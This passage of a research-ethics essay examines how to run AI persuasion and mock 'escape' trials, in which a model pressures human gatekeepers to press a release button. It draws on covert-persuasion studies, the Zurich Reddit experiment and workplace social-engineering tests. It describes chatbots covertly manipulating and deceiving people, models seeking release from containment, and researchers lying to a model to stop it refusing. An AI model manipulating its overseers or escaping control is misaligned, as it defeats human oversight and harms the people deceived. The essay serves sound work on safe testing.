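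The researchers found that existing automated methods for detecting manipulation did not predict how far people's beliefs moved. This fits the DeepMind results, where more manipulative cues did not reliably bring more success. Language models asked to predict the belief changes did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 (1 would be perfect). However, some models consistently overestimated the changes and others consistently underestimated them.

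Shen and colleagues measured only beliefs, so they did not need a fictional charity or a promise about money, but they learned less about behaviour. That would be a good trade-off for many laboratories, because a change in belief on a 0–100 scale is easier to explain and correct afterwards than a donation.

But the number of lies is a poor measure of how much harm a deception does. The DeepMind participants mostly argued about national policies and products that did not exist, whereas someone who asks for help with loneliness may be describing their own life. A chatbot that uses that person's personality profile to make them more dependent could do harm in ten messages. A laboratory can start more gently with the beneficial incentives. It can learn something about hidden steering by having the model secretly encourage people to protect their privacy or rest more, and move on to harmful goals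 only if it needs to.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Single sessions don't show what a chatbot could do to someone who uses it every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with a chatbot that argued covertly over eight weeks. They randomly assigned people to the covert chatbot, an unmodified one, or an unmodified one followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

The open conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, against 0.034 for the covert argument (21 percentage points against 1).

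Some researchers defend hidden goals on the ground that only concealment shows how dangerous a model is. This result counts heavily against that claim, since the open attempt had more than ten times the effect of the covert one. It doesn't show that openness itself makes a chatbot more persuasive, because the open chatbot could spend the whole conversation on the subject, while the covert one had to wait for it to come up.

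Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A laboratory conversation ensures that people receive the message, whereas the eight-week covert trial tested both steps together. Most of the difference probably comes from how little argument people received in the trial. Fading over time may explain some of the rest. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots' effect fell from 0.36 points to 0.21 within five weeks, so the effect of arguments from the early weeks of the covert trial could have faded before it ended.

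Concealment and realism are therefore separate choices. Even with a hidden goal, a half-hour session is unlike ordinary life if the participant has to discuss the chosen subject. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success against expert persuaders in studies has not carried over to the real world. The absence of visible cases is weak evidence about covert influence, which is hard to notice when it works, but the field experiment also suggests that the study results have not carried over.

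This is little comfort to a security team. Guards cannot avoid the question of release because deciding it is their job, whereas a member of the public can go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. A tiny average effect is also less reassuring for guards than for an electorate, because one guard giving in may be enough to release the AI.

How badly the covert trial treated its participants depends on what they had agreed to. People who enrol knowing that researchers may have altered their chatbot have accepted some risk of being misled, even if few would expect two months of argument. People who believe they have an ordinary assistant haven't accepted that risk, and they may rely on the assistant for decisions unrelated to the study. Both groups need to learn afterwards which view the chatbot was arguing against, so that they can reconsider anything it told them.

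### Why economists ban deception

Experimental economists would object to the invented charities and the market replay more than to the hidden goal. The journal *Experimental Economics* does not publish studies that deceive participants, and many economics laboratories forbid deception. Their reasons are mainly practical. Economists pay participants according to their choices, and the money influences only those who believe the instructions. A laboratory that lies about payment may also make participants doubt other laboratories' promises.

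Economists generally accept withholding information from participants. John Hey, an experimental economist, argued in 1998 that there is a great difference between not telling subjects things and telling them the wrong things. By that standard, a laboratory may withhold the model's goal from participants but may not tell them about a charity that doesn't exist.

Psychologists permit deception under the conditions set out in their professional codes. They argue that some behaviour appears only when people do not know what a study is about, and that a mild falsehood does little harm if the researcher explains it soon afterwards. They could also fairly argue that withholding information can mislead people as much as lying does. A participant told only that an AI will help them learn about two funds will assume that it is neutral, and is no better off than if the researcher had lied.

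That objection is right about the participant's experience, but it doesn't address the worry about shared trust. If researchers never state anything false, participants can at least rely on what they are told about pay, risks and how to leave. This trust is especially important in escape trials, because gatekeepers already suspect that the button does nothing, and those who have learned that an earlier study's charity and investments were fake have even less reason to take the button seriously. Many AI trials recruit from the same few crowd-work platforms, so one laboratory's deception may make participants distrust another laboratory's trial.

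### What deception does to participants

The evidence is mixed on whether deceiving participants makes them suspicious in later studies. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter deceived some participants in one experiment and invited them back for another. The deception affected who returned and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. But in *Much Ado About Deception* (2012), Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson ran two experiments and found no effect on later behaviour, whether participants had been deceived or only knew that researchers used deception.

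Most participants do not seem to resent being deceived. Stephanie Smith and Deborah Richardson surveyed 464 psychology students for *Amelioration of Deception and Harm in Psychological Research* (1983). Students who had taken part in deceptive experiments rated the experience more favourably than the others, and good debriefing seemed to remove the bad feelings that some of them reported. Nicholas Epley and Chuck Huff (1998) also found few ill effects among students they had deceived, though those who learned of the deception were more suspicious of experiments and remained so three months later.

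These findings justify some confidence about mild, brief deception followed by a proper explanation, but they are less reassuring about AI trials. The participants were mostly students, who may expect psychologists to trick them, and anyone who was seriously upset may have avoided the follow-up. It is also easier to accept that a task had a hidden purpose than that a machine has changed your mind about something you care about.

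Rauchfleisch and Jungherr give a hint of how people judge that kind of concealment. Reading the chatbot's instructions did not make participants significantly angrier, but it did make them find the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and support stronger penalties against the campaign. In a trial, the laboratory runs the chatbot, so participants may leave calm and still think the laboratory behaved badly. A questionnaire that covers only distress would miss this.

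Suspicion isn't always a harm. Participants who become more wary of chatbots during a trial may be better protected than before. Distrust of researchers does harm them, though, and it also harms the laboratories that want to recruit them.

### Choosing the least deceptive version that works

A laboratory can decide what to conceal by starting from full disclosure and moving away from it only where it has to:

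1. Decide whom the participants represent, and tell them everything those people would know in real life.
2. If some other fact would spoil the measurement, leave it out without saying anything false. Then check with a few outsiders what they conclude from the silence.
3. If they conclude something false that they would care about, or if the study needs a false statement, ask participants to authorise deception in advance.
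4. Deceive people without authorisation only if asking for it would ruin the result and no honest design could answer the question. Describe the plan first to people like the participants, and drop it if many of them object.

At every step, the laboratory should tell participants the truth about risks, payment, privacy and how to leave. It should also stop the model from lying about these things.

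When the gatekeepers in a button trial stand in for security staff, the first step settles almost every question about what to conceal, because they should know what real guards would know, including that the AI may lie.

If the gatekeepers stand in for the public, the laboratory has a reason to withhold the model's goal. It can truthfully tell the gatekeepers that they will chat with an AI and control a button. Outsiders who read this briefing will probably assume that the AI has no goal involving the button. That assumption is false, and a gatekeeper would care that it is. The laboratory should therefore take the third step and have participants agree that they may be misled about the study's purpose.

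The laboratory may worry that this request will put people on guard. *Just the Facts* suggests that the loss could be small, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is a reason to expect a larger one if the notice goes into detail. Measuring the loss could take nearly five times as many people as the trial itself. If the model raises the release rate from 5% to 15% among people who suspect nothing, and the request halves that increase, the laboratory would have to distinguish 15% from 10%. By the formula it used to plan the trial, this takes about 685 people in each group, compared with 140 for the trial. It is better to use the authorised version and report that unsuspecting people might give in more often.

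The button does nothing, so the laboratory needs to think about the stakes. It can tell gatekeepers that the button does nothing and ask them to act as if pressing it would release the AI. Or it can give the button a small real consequence, for example by donating £2 to charity for each gatekeeper who has not pressed it by the end. With 280 gatekeepers, this costs at most £560. The donation gives people a reason to refuse, so fewer will press than if pressing had no consequence, but it applies equally to the group that only chats. The laboratory must then donate as promised, and only for those who held out.

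The laboratory should not tell gatekeepers that the button is connected to a live system. Many would not believe it, and those who believed it and pressed anyway would think, until someone explained, that they had let something dangerous out. This would frighten the people who took the instructions most seriously. A real donation can make the decision matter without frightening them.

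## Testing people who have not agreed: workplaces and online forums

The gatekeepers in the button trial know that they are in a study, even if the laboratory hides its purpose. A security team may want to know whether its staff would release a model on an ordinary working day, when nobody has told them to expect an attempt. Companies have long used unannounced tests to check their defences against human attackers. In a social-engineering test, hired testers try to trick an organisation's staff into opening a door, revealing a password or clicking a link. The employer agrees to the test, but the staff usually find out only afterwards, if at all.

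### What an employer can permit

Organisational consent is permission from an employer or platform, not from the people being tested. It lets testers do things that would otherwise be trespass or unauthorised access, but only on property and systems the organisation controls. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers at a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building and did not know about the test. An employer likewise has no authority over an employee's home, private phone or personal accounts.

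Testers and employers put the limits of a test in writing. The US standards agency NIST includes a template for these agreements in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). A good agreement names the places, systems, dates and permitted methods, and someone who can stop the test.

A practitioner's essay, *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* (2017), describes what can happen without firm limits. Testers threatened support staff, and one smashed an engineer's car window to steal a laptop. Another followed an employee home about half a dozen times to attack her home network. She thought she had a stalker, called the police and later quit. The writer had seen borderline or inappropriate behaviour in about half of such tests, but acknowledged that the true share might be 5 or 10%. One person's recollections can't establish the rate, but a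 written ban would have covered all of these incidents.

The agreement should also ban some pretexts (the false stories that testers tell), even if a real attacker would use them. In 2021, the British rail company West Midlands Trains emailed its staff promising a bonus for their work during the pandemic, and those who clicked learned that it was a phishing test. The test was realistic, because criminals promise money too, but it exploited the staff's reasonable hope of being thanked. In an escape trial, the banned subjects should include pay, redundancies, illness, family emergencies and anything the model could discover about a guard's private life.

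Testers do not always have to deceive everyone. *Two Methodologies for Physical Penetration Testing Using Social Engineering* (2010), by Trajce Dimkov and colleagues, describes two ways of testing whether someone can obtain an object such as a laptop. The person responsible for the laptop knows about the test in one method, where the testers deceive only the people around that person, but not in the other. A laboratory could similarly tell the shift leader about an escape trial, so that at least one person on duty can calm things down.

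### Who appears in the report

NIST advises organisations to use test results to improve their security and not to single out individuals. In *Necessity for Ethics in Social Engineering Research*, however, Mouton, Malan and colleagues (2015) argue that three ethical theories all permit testers to give management the names of employees who fell for a test. The paper judges ten dilemmas by these theories, which are virtue ethics (what a person of good character would do), utilitarianism (what produces the best overall consequences) and deontology (what moral rules allow).

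That conclusion requires generous assumptions about management. The utilitarian argument depends on the assumption that the employer will train the employees instead of dismissing them, and the deontological one on the assumption that management has asked for a full report. Mouton and colleagues recognise that managers may want to dismiss an employee who failed, and that being named in the report could damage that person's career. Testers cannot control what managers do with a list of names, so it is safer to report results only for groups.

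Their analysis of blame is more persuasive. In one scenario, a security guard patrols three sides of a building exactly as instructed while a tester picks a lock on the fourth. Punishing the guard would be wrong under all three theories. Likewise, if a guard in an escape trial follows the written procedure and the model still gets out, the laboratory should count that as a failure of the procedure rather than punish the guard.

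### Does accepting the job mean accepting the test?

The argument that employment implies consent starts from the employer's right to check that its security works, and staff are part of that security. By taking the job, staff agreed to follow the security rules and to let the employer check that they do. A useful check has to resemble a real attack, and real attackers lie, so on this argument staff have agreed to let their employer lie to them in a test.

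An employer's right to test its staff is hard to dispute, since a laboratory that relied on human guards to contain a dangerous model and never tested them would be negligent. But that right doesn't justify every method of testing, just as a shop's right to count the money in the till doesn't allow it to search the cashier's house.

The claim that staff agreed when they took the job is much weaker. They did not choose the test, and they could not have known from a general promise to follow security policy that they might face half an hour of emotional pressure from a chatbot. They cannot refuse a test they don't know about, and those who do know may fear that refusing will count against them. Mouton and colleagues discuss a radio prankster who gets permission from the victim's friends or family, and note that this is not the same as permission from the victim. An employer has more right to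 give permission than a friend does because it sets the duties of the job. But it also has more power over the person, so its agreement is poor evidence of what that person would accept.

A test can sometimes be realistic without deceiving the person under attack. *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* recommends asking one employee to play the victim and hand over a password, then testing whether the rest of the organisation notices. A laboratory could likewise ask one guard to release the model in a mock setting and see how quickly the others respond. This would show what happens after a guard gives in, which a laboratory needs to know however good its guards are, but it can't show how often guards give in.

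Employment is not consent to deception, but it can justify some tests, as it justifies a surprise fire drill. Employers do not ask each employee to agree to a drill, and few employees feel wronged by it, because it is short, clearly related to safety and harmless to anyone who is slow. The comparison fails if the employer penalises people who do badly in the test, for example by withholding a bonus. It also fails if the employer wants to publish the results as research, because running a business does not include enrolling staff in studies. A laboratory that plans to publish needs an ethics committee to waive consent, under the conditions that apply to any other covert study.

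Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson defended such waivers in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (2007). They argued that surveys and laboratory tasks give a poor picture of how people respond to phishing, so some experiments have to imitate real attacks on people who don't expect them. Their case is strongest for a single email that collects no passwords. A half-hour conversation that adapts to a person's replies is harder to keep at minimal risk.

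### Who objects to being tested

People who run security tests may be bad judges of how others will feel about the tests. Tarah Wheeler and Roy Iverson surveyed more than 500 workers on whether internal tests were morally acceptable, including threatening emails, bribery and planting files on employees' devices. ITPro's *Ethics of red team security testing questioned in new report* says that staff in areas such as human resources and law were nine times more likely than security staff to object to receiving a phishing email. They were also four times more likely to object to testers targeting receptionists to get into a building, and three times more likely to object to testers impersonating important people.

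The survey also found that people minded some tests about four and a half times more when they imagined being the target than when they imagined running the test. This was true even of security professionals. Wheeler and Iverson had heard of testers leaving executives out of a test because the executives did not want the disruption.

These ratios do not show how common the objections are. "Nine times more likely" could mean 9% against 1%, or 90% against 10%, and the difference matters to an employer deciding whether a test is acceptable. People may also react differently to a real test than to an imagined one. Still, a security team should not approve an escape trial just because its own members would not mind it. It should first describe the plan to people in other departments. Senior managers should be as eligible for testing as anyone else who can lift a restriction.

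### A large trial of simulated phishing

Employers often defend simulated phishing as training that benefits the staff. Anyone who clicks on the fake email usually sees a page explaining the mistake. The US health department recommends monthly simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations.

The benefit of phishing training seems to be small. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider. More than 19,500 employees were sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different training pages if they clicked, while a control group saw only an error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by about 2 percentage points. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds.

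The choice of email mattered much more. Only 1 to 2% of recipients fell for the dull ones, but more than 30% fell for some of the others. Over the whole trial, more than 56% of employees clicked at least once. A list of people who failed a particular test would therefore have depended heavily on who happened to receive the most convincing email, which is another good reason to leave names out of the report.

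Results from ordinary workplace programmes are harder to interpret, because only the people who click on a simulated phishing email receive training. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) allowed for this statistically in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* and found that employees who engaged with the training page were more likely to keep clicking than those who dismissed it. One explanation is that people grow bolder when a mistake has no consequences. Employers shouldn't respond by punishing mistakes, but they also can't assume that getting through one simulated attack prepares a guard for a real one.

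A laboratory should be wary of justifying an unannounced escape trial as good training for the guards. The trial would have to be worth running for what it reveals about the laboratory's security.

### The University of Zurich experiment

The Reddit users in the University of Zurich's covert test had no employer to consent for them. The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments.

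In April 2024, the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received a request for ethics review of a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, one of the project's four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The ethics committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, as quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not legally binding. The researchers then broke the forum's rules and did not inform its users about the study.

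The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks. In total, the accounts posted 1,783 AI comments, which earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions of the system. A generic version received only the text of the user's post. A personalised version also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. A third version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every version, the system wrote 16 possible replies and a language model chose one to post. The researchers say a member of their team reviewed every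 comment for harmful content.

In the prompt for inferring personal attributes, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably wanted to prevent the model from refusing. The statement described the consent they should have obtained, and they knew they didn't have it.

Many comments came from invented people. The moderators' announcement, *META* (2025, AI Incident Database), quotes a comment by an account posing as a male survivor of statutory rape. Other accounts posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the 1,532 comments later made public included a first-person claim to a social, professional or personal identity.

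The generic version earned deltas for 17% of its comments, the personalised version for 18%, and the version trained on successful comments for 9%, compared with a human baseline of about 3%. Profiling users, one of the most intrusive parts of the study, therefore made almost no measurable difference.

The draft excludes posts that users later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. The rates could be misleading if users were more likely to delete posts after certain kinds of argument. Across all 1,783 comments, the 137 deltas give a rate of about 8%. This is still well above the human baseline, though the two figures may not count comments in the same way.

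### Warning, apology and withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and informed the forum's users on 26 April, almost six weeks after the disclosure. By then, some users had been relying on invented testimony for months.

The university told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also said that the project had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Its ethics committee had no power to block publication. The moderators objected that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to experiment on online communities.

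Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, apologised to the forum's users and, as Research Live reports, permanently stopped using the data.

It remains unclear who was responsible for the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards. On that account, no Zurich researcher was working on the study while it ran. Yet the draft cites approval from the university's ethics committee, and the university issued the formal warning. If researchers can take an approval with them when they leave, somebody has to check whether it still applies.

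The university promised an investigation and a stricter review process that would involve online communities before an experiment starts. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo spoke to her. Neither the university's investigation nor Reddit's legal demands appear to have produced a public result. The comments became available for research after Reddit authorised the moderators to release them, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed them in 2026.

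### The researchers' defence

In a statement quoted by Vivian Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers mainly argued that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them. They added that the topic was important to society and that asking for consent beforehand was impractical.

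The moderators replied that the live experiment showed nothing new, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on forum users. But a downloaded discussion can't show whether a particular person would have changed their mind in reply to a new comment, which the live experiment could test.

The researchers could have kept the trial realistic without the profiling and without having the AI claim to be a rape survivor. They could also have asked the moderators for permission without alerting individual users. The moderators say they would have refused, which helps explain why nobody asked, but a likely refusal is a reason to change the plan or find another forum. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the moderators have helped with other studies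 and welcome researchers who approach them first.

Researchers can study covert persuasion in everyday conversations without targeting strangers in somebody else's community. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, for example, hid their chatbot's purpose for eight weeks from people who were participants in a study, although their design has ethical problems of its own.

The researchers also argued that the experiment was small and carefully supervised. Their accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day, about 0.2% of the forum's daily average of 7,000. That small share does not lessen the deception of the people who argued with an account posing as a survivor. The Decoder also found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. If a reviewer approved that comment, the review was a weak safeguard.

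The moderators say that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. This would have been a serious fault even if participants had consented, because a committee can assess only the experiment that researchers describe to it. An escape trial should likewise go back for review if researchers introduce a new model, a new instruction to manipulate or access to personal data.

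### Harm to the community

Some of the harm was to the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told the *Washington Post* that he felt violated. He had joined because it was "a safe human place". He also thought the researchers meant well and were right to worry about AI.

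Researchers cannot repair this kind of harm by contacting each person who received a comment, because other users also read the discussions and may now suspect genuine survivors of being bots. Sen and colleagues note that researchers who post publicly cannot control who interacts with their bots. These researchers therefore cannot list the people affected, let alone ask for their consent.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, would not rule out research without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she says she would have asked for the moderators' authorisation and for a debriefing that let users withdraw their data. She compares moderators to a school's administration, which researchers must ask before studying pupils. She also thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the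 low-risk category, but admits that she might not have foreseen this as a committee member.

Moderators' permission has the same limits as an employer's. It protects the community's rules and gives someone who knows the members a chance to object, but it isn't consent from the members. The moderators of r/changemyview are also volunteers who did not sign up to supervise experiments. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a writer for Pursuit asks why, if so, Reddit did not act sooner. Researchers who want to work on a platform should ask both the company and the moderators for permission.

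If a laboratory secretly uses its own AI tools to pressure staff in a trial, the staff may stop trusting those tools or the security team that planned the trial. Worse, they may hide mistakes they would previously have reported. The laboratory can watch for this by comparing how often staff report suspicious behaviour before and after the trial. The harm from a fall in reporting could easily outweigh the trial's benefits.

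### When guards could go without individual warning

Suppose that the laboratory has finished its button trial with volunteers and wants to know whether guards on duty behave in the same way. It could test them without warning each guard on the day, but only under strict conditions:

1. The volunteer trial has left an important question that only guards on duty can answer.
2. The decision to release the model already belongs to the guard's job, and a written procedure explains how to handle a request.
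3. The restriction and the release are mock ones on an isolated system, so nothing the guard does can cause real damage.
4. The model may give reasons, but the laboratory does not instruct it to manipulate. It has no personal information about the guard and may not use the banned pretexts.
5. The guard can refuse, end the conversation or call a colleague, as on any other day.
6. Someone outside the guard's chain of command watches the session and can stop it.
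7. Managers receive results only for groups large enough to hide individuals, and agree in writing not to use them in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal.
8. An independent ethics committee and representatives of the staff approve the plan, and guards learn the truth soon after the session.

The ban on manipulation will disappoint some security teams, since a dangerous model would not obey it. But the laboratory can still test manipulation on volunteers who have accepted it. If they release a manipulative model far more often than one that only gives reasons, the laboratory already knows it has a problem and does not need to repeat the test on people who never agreed to it.

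A guard who believes a model is trying to escape may shut down a service, wake the head of security or call the police. The laboratory must also tell someone on the emergency team about the test, so that they can step in before the alarm causes damage. That person should let the guard finish the correct response where it is safe, because interrupting it would teach staff that raising the alarm is a mistake.

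Guards will also warn one another, which is good security practice but spoils later sessions. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a phishing study that randomly divided employees into 30 groups so that people in the same department would be less likely to alert each other. Researchers running an escape trial can spread sessions across sites or test several guards at once, but they should never ask guards to keep quiet about a suspicious model.

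### General notice or no notice

A general notice tells staff what kind of deception to expect and that the laboratory will test them at unannounced times. It might say that during the coming year an AI system may ask them to lift a restriction, that the request may be a test, and that nobody will be penalized for the result. It would also list the pretexts that tests may not use and explain how to opt out.

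One reader of Retraction Watch, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested something similar for forums. When a plan has to stay secret, the people affected can still say whether they accept that type of secret. The researchers could have asked users of r/changemyview whether they would allow occasional undisclosed AI comments for research. The reader expected most to say no, which would have been useful to know before the experiment.

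A general notice makes staff more alert, but real guards should expect escape attempts anyway. The effect should also fade, because a guard who works 220 shifts a year and faces two tests has less than a 1% chance of meeting one on any given shift.

Experience with phishing suggests that the loss of realism would be tolerable. At UC San Diego Health, employees still often clicked after seeing a training page, even though they then knew that their employer sent fake emails. Reminders can have some effect, however. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which emails warning of consequences for future failures worked as well as training. The laboratory can check for this effect by scheduling tests at random times over the year. If guards resist well in the first month but give in more often by the sixth, the early results reflect the notice.

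A notice could also make guards less careful if they suspect a test and know that failing has no consequences. The laboratory should therefore use the notice to tell staff to treat every request as real, and ask them afterwards whether they suspected a test. Even after the trial, a guard who has got used to tests might dismiss a genuine escape attempt as another test.

Giving the guards no notice avoids these problems only in the first round. It may produce the most realistic result, but nobody can opt out, and the guards learn that their employer was willing to deceive them and had never told them so. Once the first guards know what happened, the rest will probably hear about it. A laboratory that plans more than one round will then be testing people who have been warned by rumour, without the assurances or the chance to refuse that a formal notice would offer.

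Opting out also has a drawback. If 12 of 60 guards decline, the results describe only the other 48, and those who declined may be the ones who expected to give in. The laboratory should report how many declined, as it would in a trial with volunteers. It can still protect the model by requiring two people to approve any release, a sensible rule even if every guard had agreed to the test.

For a laboratory's own staff, general notice is the better choice. The laboratory would need to convince the ethics committee and the staff representatives that notice would distort the result before running even a single test without it.

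## Briefing participants and getting consent

Volunteers in the button trial need more information than a general notice would give staff, because most of them have no idea what guarding an AI involves. The laboratory first gives them a consent form that describes what may happen to them, so that they can decide whether to take part, and then instructions that explain the job of gatekeeper.

The table gives an adequate and an inadequate wording for each point on the consent form. The wordings are for the harder case, in which the gatekeepers represent the public and the laboratory withholds the model's goal. The gatekeepers earn £10 for 50 minutes, including the briefing and debriefing, and a £2 bonus if they do not release the model.

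| Point | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| The task | "You will chat with an AI model for up to 30 minutes. A button on your screen lifts a mock restriction on the model, and your job is to leave the restriction in place." | "You will take part in a study of online communication." |
| What the partner may do | "The model may put emotional pressure on you, for example by trying to make you feel guilty or afraid. Some of what it writes may be false." | "AI models sometimes make mistakes." |
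| What we may withhold | "We cannot explain the full purpose of the study until the end, and we may mislead you about it. Please continue only if you accept this." | "We may leave out some details for scientific reasons." |
| What we record | "We will keep your messages and a record of any button press for two years. Only our research team and one outside reviewer will read the messages." | "We may use your data for research." |
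| How to stop | "You can click 'Leave the study' at any time without giving a reason. You will still receive the full £10." | "You may withdraw at any time. We pay for completed sessions." |
| What happens afterwards | "When you finish or leave, we will offer you a full explanation, which takes about ten minutes. You can then ask us to delete your data." | "You can read about our results when we publish them." |

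Everyone should read the same consent form, including the people who will only chat with the model. Nobody knows yet which group each person will join, so a form that says what "may" happen is accurate for all of them. If the gatekeepers represent security staff, the laboratory should add that the model will try to talk them into releasing it. The laboratory can then usually drop the sentence about misleading them.

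### The AI and what it may do

Participants in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* knew that they were talking to an AI, but received only a weak warning that information might not be accurate. In the last experiment, more than 80% of the claims that Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made in support of a conspiracy theory were false.

*Tailored Truths* (2025) describes a less honest warning. People who signed up had to agree to a statement that language models are sometimes prone to "hallucinations", in which they make things up. But the researchers had some of the models invent statistics on purpose to strengthen their arguments. The researchers explain that a more specific warning might have affected the results, which is a fair reason for saying less. But "hallucination" suggests an accident, so the warning misled people about why the model might write something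 false. "Some of what it writes may be false" is just as vague and avoids this problem.

Shen and colleagues warned participants of "mild persuasive language or emotionally charged topics". But they instructed the chatbot to use manipulative tactics whenever it had a hidden incentive, so nobody could promise in advance that the result would be mild. A laboratory should instead describe the strongest pressure it saw the model use in rehearsal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gave a similarly specific warning to professionals who were asked to review harmful and harmless prompts. Its information sheet listed the kinds of content they would see, including self-harm and violent crime.

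Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also did not ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Researchers who disclose that the partner is an AI can still withhold its methods. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew they would talk with a chatbot that mimics human behaviour, but they learned about its conversational strategies only in a later interview.

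### Agreeing to be misled

A request for authorised deception can be very short. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the researchers told students on the consent form that the study required some deception and that a full debriefing would follow. In the first experiment, models that had given good advice on earlier questions could talk these students into wrong answers. The study had no comparison group without the notice, so it is unclear whether the notice weakened the effect, but it did not eliminate it.

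Telling participants "We may leave out some details" covers incomplete disclosure but not deception. It would not be enough for studies like *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), in which researchers told participants that they would judge the accuracy of AI-generated content. The study actually examined how people react when an AI refuses to answer, and the seemingly live replies came from a script.

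Some false beliefs do participants little harm. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people knew they would use a language model and researchers would analyse their conversations, but some read a description that did not match the model they used. A gatekeeper who wrongly assumes that the model has no goal involving the button is worse off, because they are less prepared to resist pressure.

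### Who will read the conversation

People under pressure may write things they would not want strangers to read, and researchers differ widely in how much of the transcripts they publish. Anyone can browse the conversations from the first conspiracy experiment online, but Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 examples because the UK AI Security Institute does not allow them to share the rest. The conversations often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion to train a more persuasive model. Either policy may be reasonable, but participants should know which one applies before they type anything.

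The consent form in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) is unusually clear about how participants' data would be handled. Participants, who used a chatbot for about two weeks, learned that its provider, OpenAI, would also process their messages. They could redact particular messages, which the researchers would then delete. The button trial could offer the same choice. Gatekeepers might delete the message in which they explained giving in, so the laboratory should keep the record of the button press and note that some text is missing.

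### Leaving without losing money

The same consent form is a poor model for handling withdrawal. Participants received a $75 gift card only if they completed every part of the study on time, so someone who withdrew on the thirteenth day, with the work nearly finished, would have received nothing.

*RealityTest* (2026) has a better arrangement. People could withdraw by closing the browser and still be paid in proportion to the answers they had given. That seems fair for a questionnaire, but in the button trial it would keep distressed gatekeepers talking for the money. If 20 of the 280 gatekeepers left halfway through their 50 minutes, paying them in full would cost the laboratory only £100 more than paying them in proportion.

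A "Leave the study" button that leads straight to the debriefing is better than relying on people to close the browser, which is easy but skips the debriefing. It should sit outside the chat window, where the model cannot interfere with it. A laboratory can require a minimum number of exchanges before people end the conversation and move on to the next questions, but the minimum must never apply to leaving the study.

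### How warnings and labels change the result

An AI label seems to matter no more on a written message than in a conversation with a chatbot. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The researchers told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and this effect did not differ significantly between the labels.

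Warnings about the AI's purpose are less predictable. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a notice showing exactly what the campaign had told the chatbot to do halved persuasion. Even people who did not see the notice knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so knowing that someone has an interest seems to protect people much less than reading their instructions to the chatbot. *Just the Facts* found that neither a plain warning that the AI would try to change people's minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate had much effect.

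Notices seem to deter few people. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 1,025 people reached a card with either an AI label or the full notice, and only 15 of them left before the chat began.

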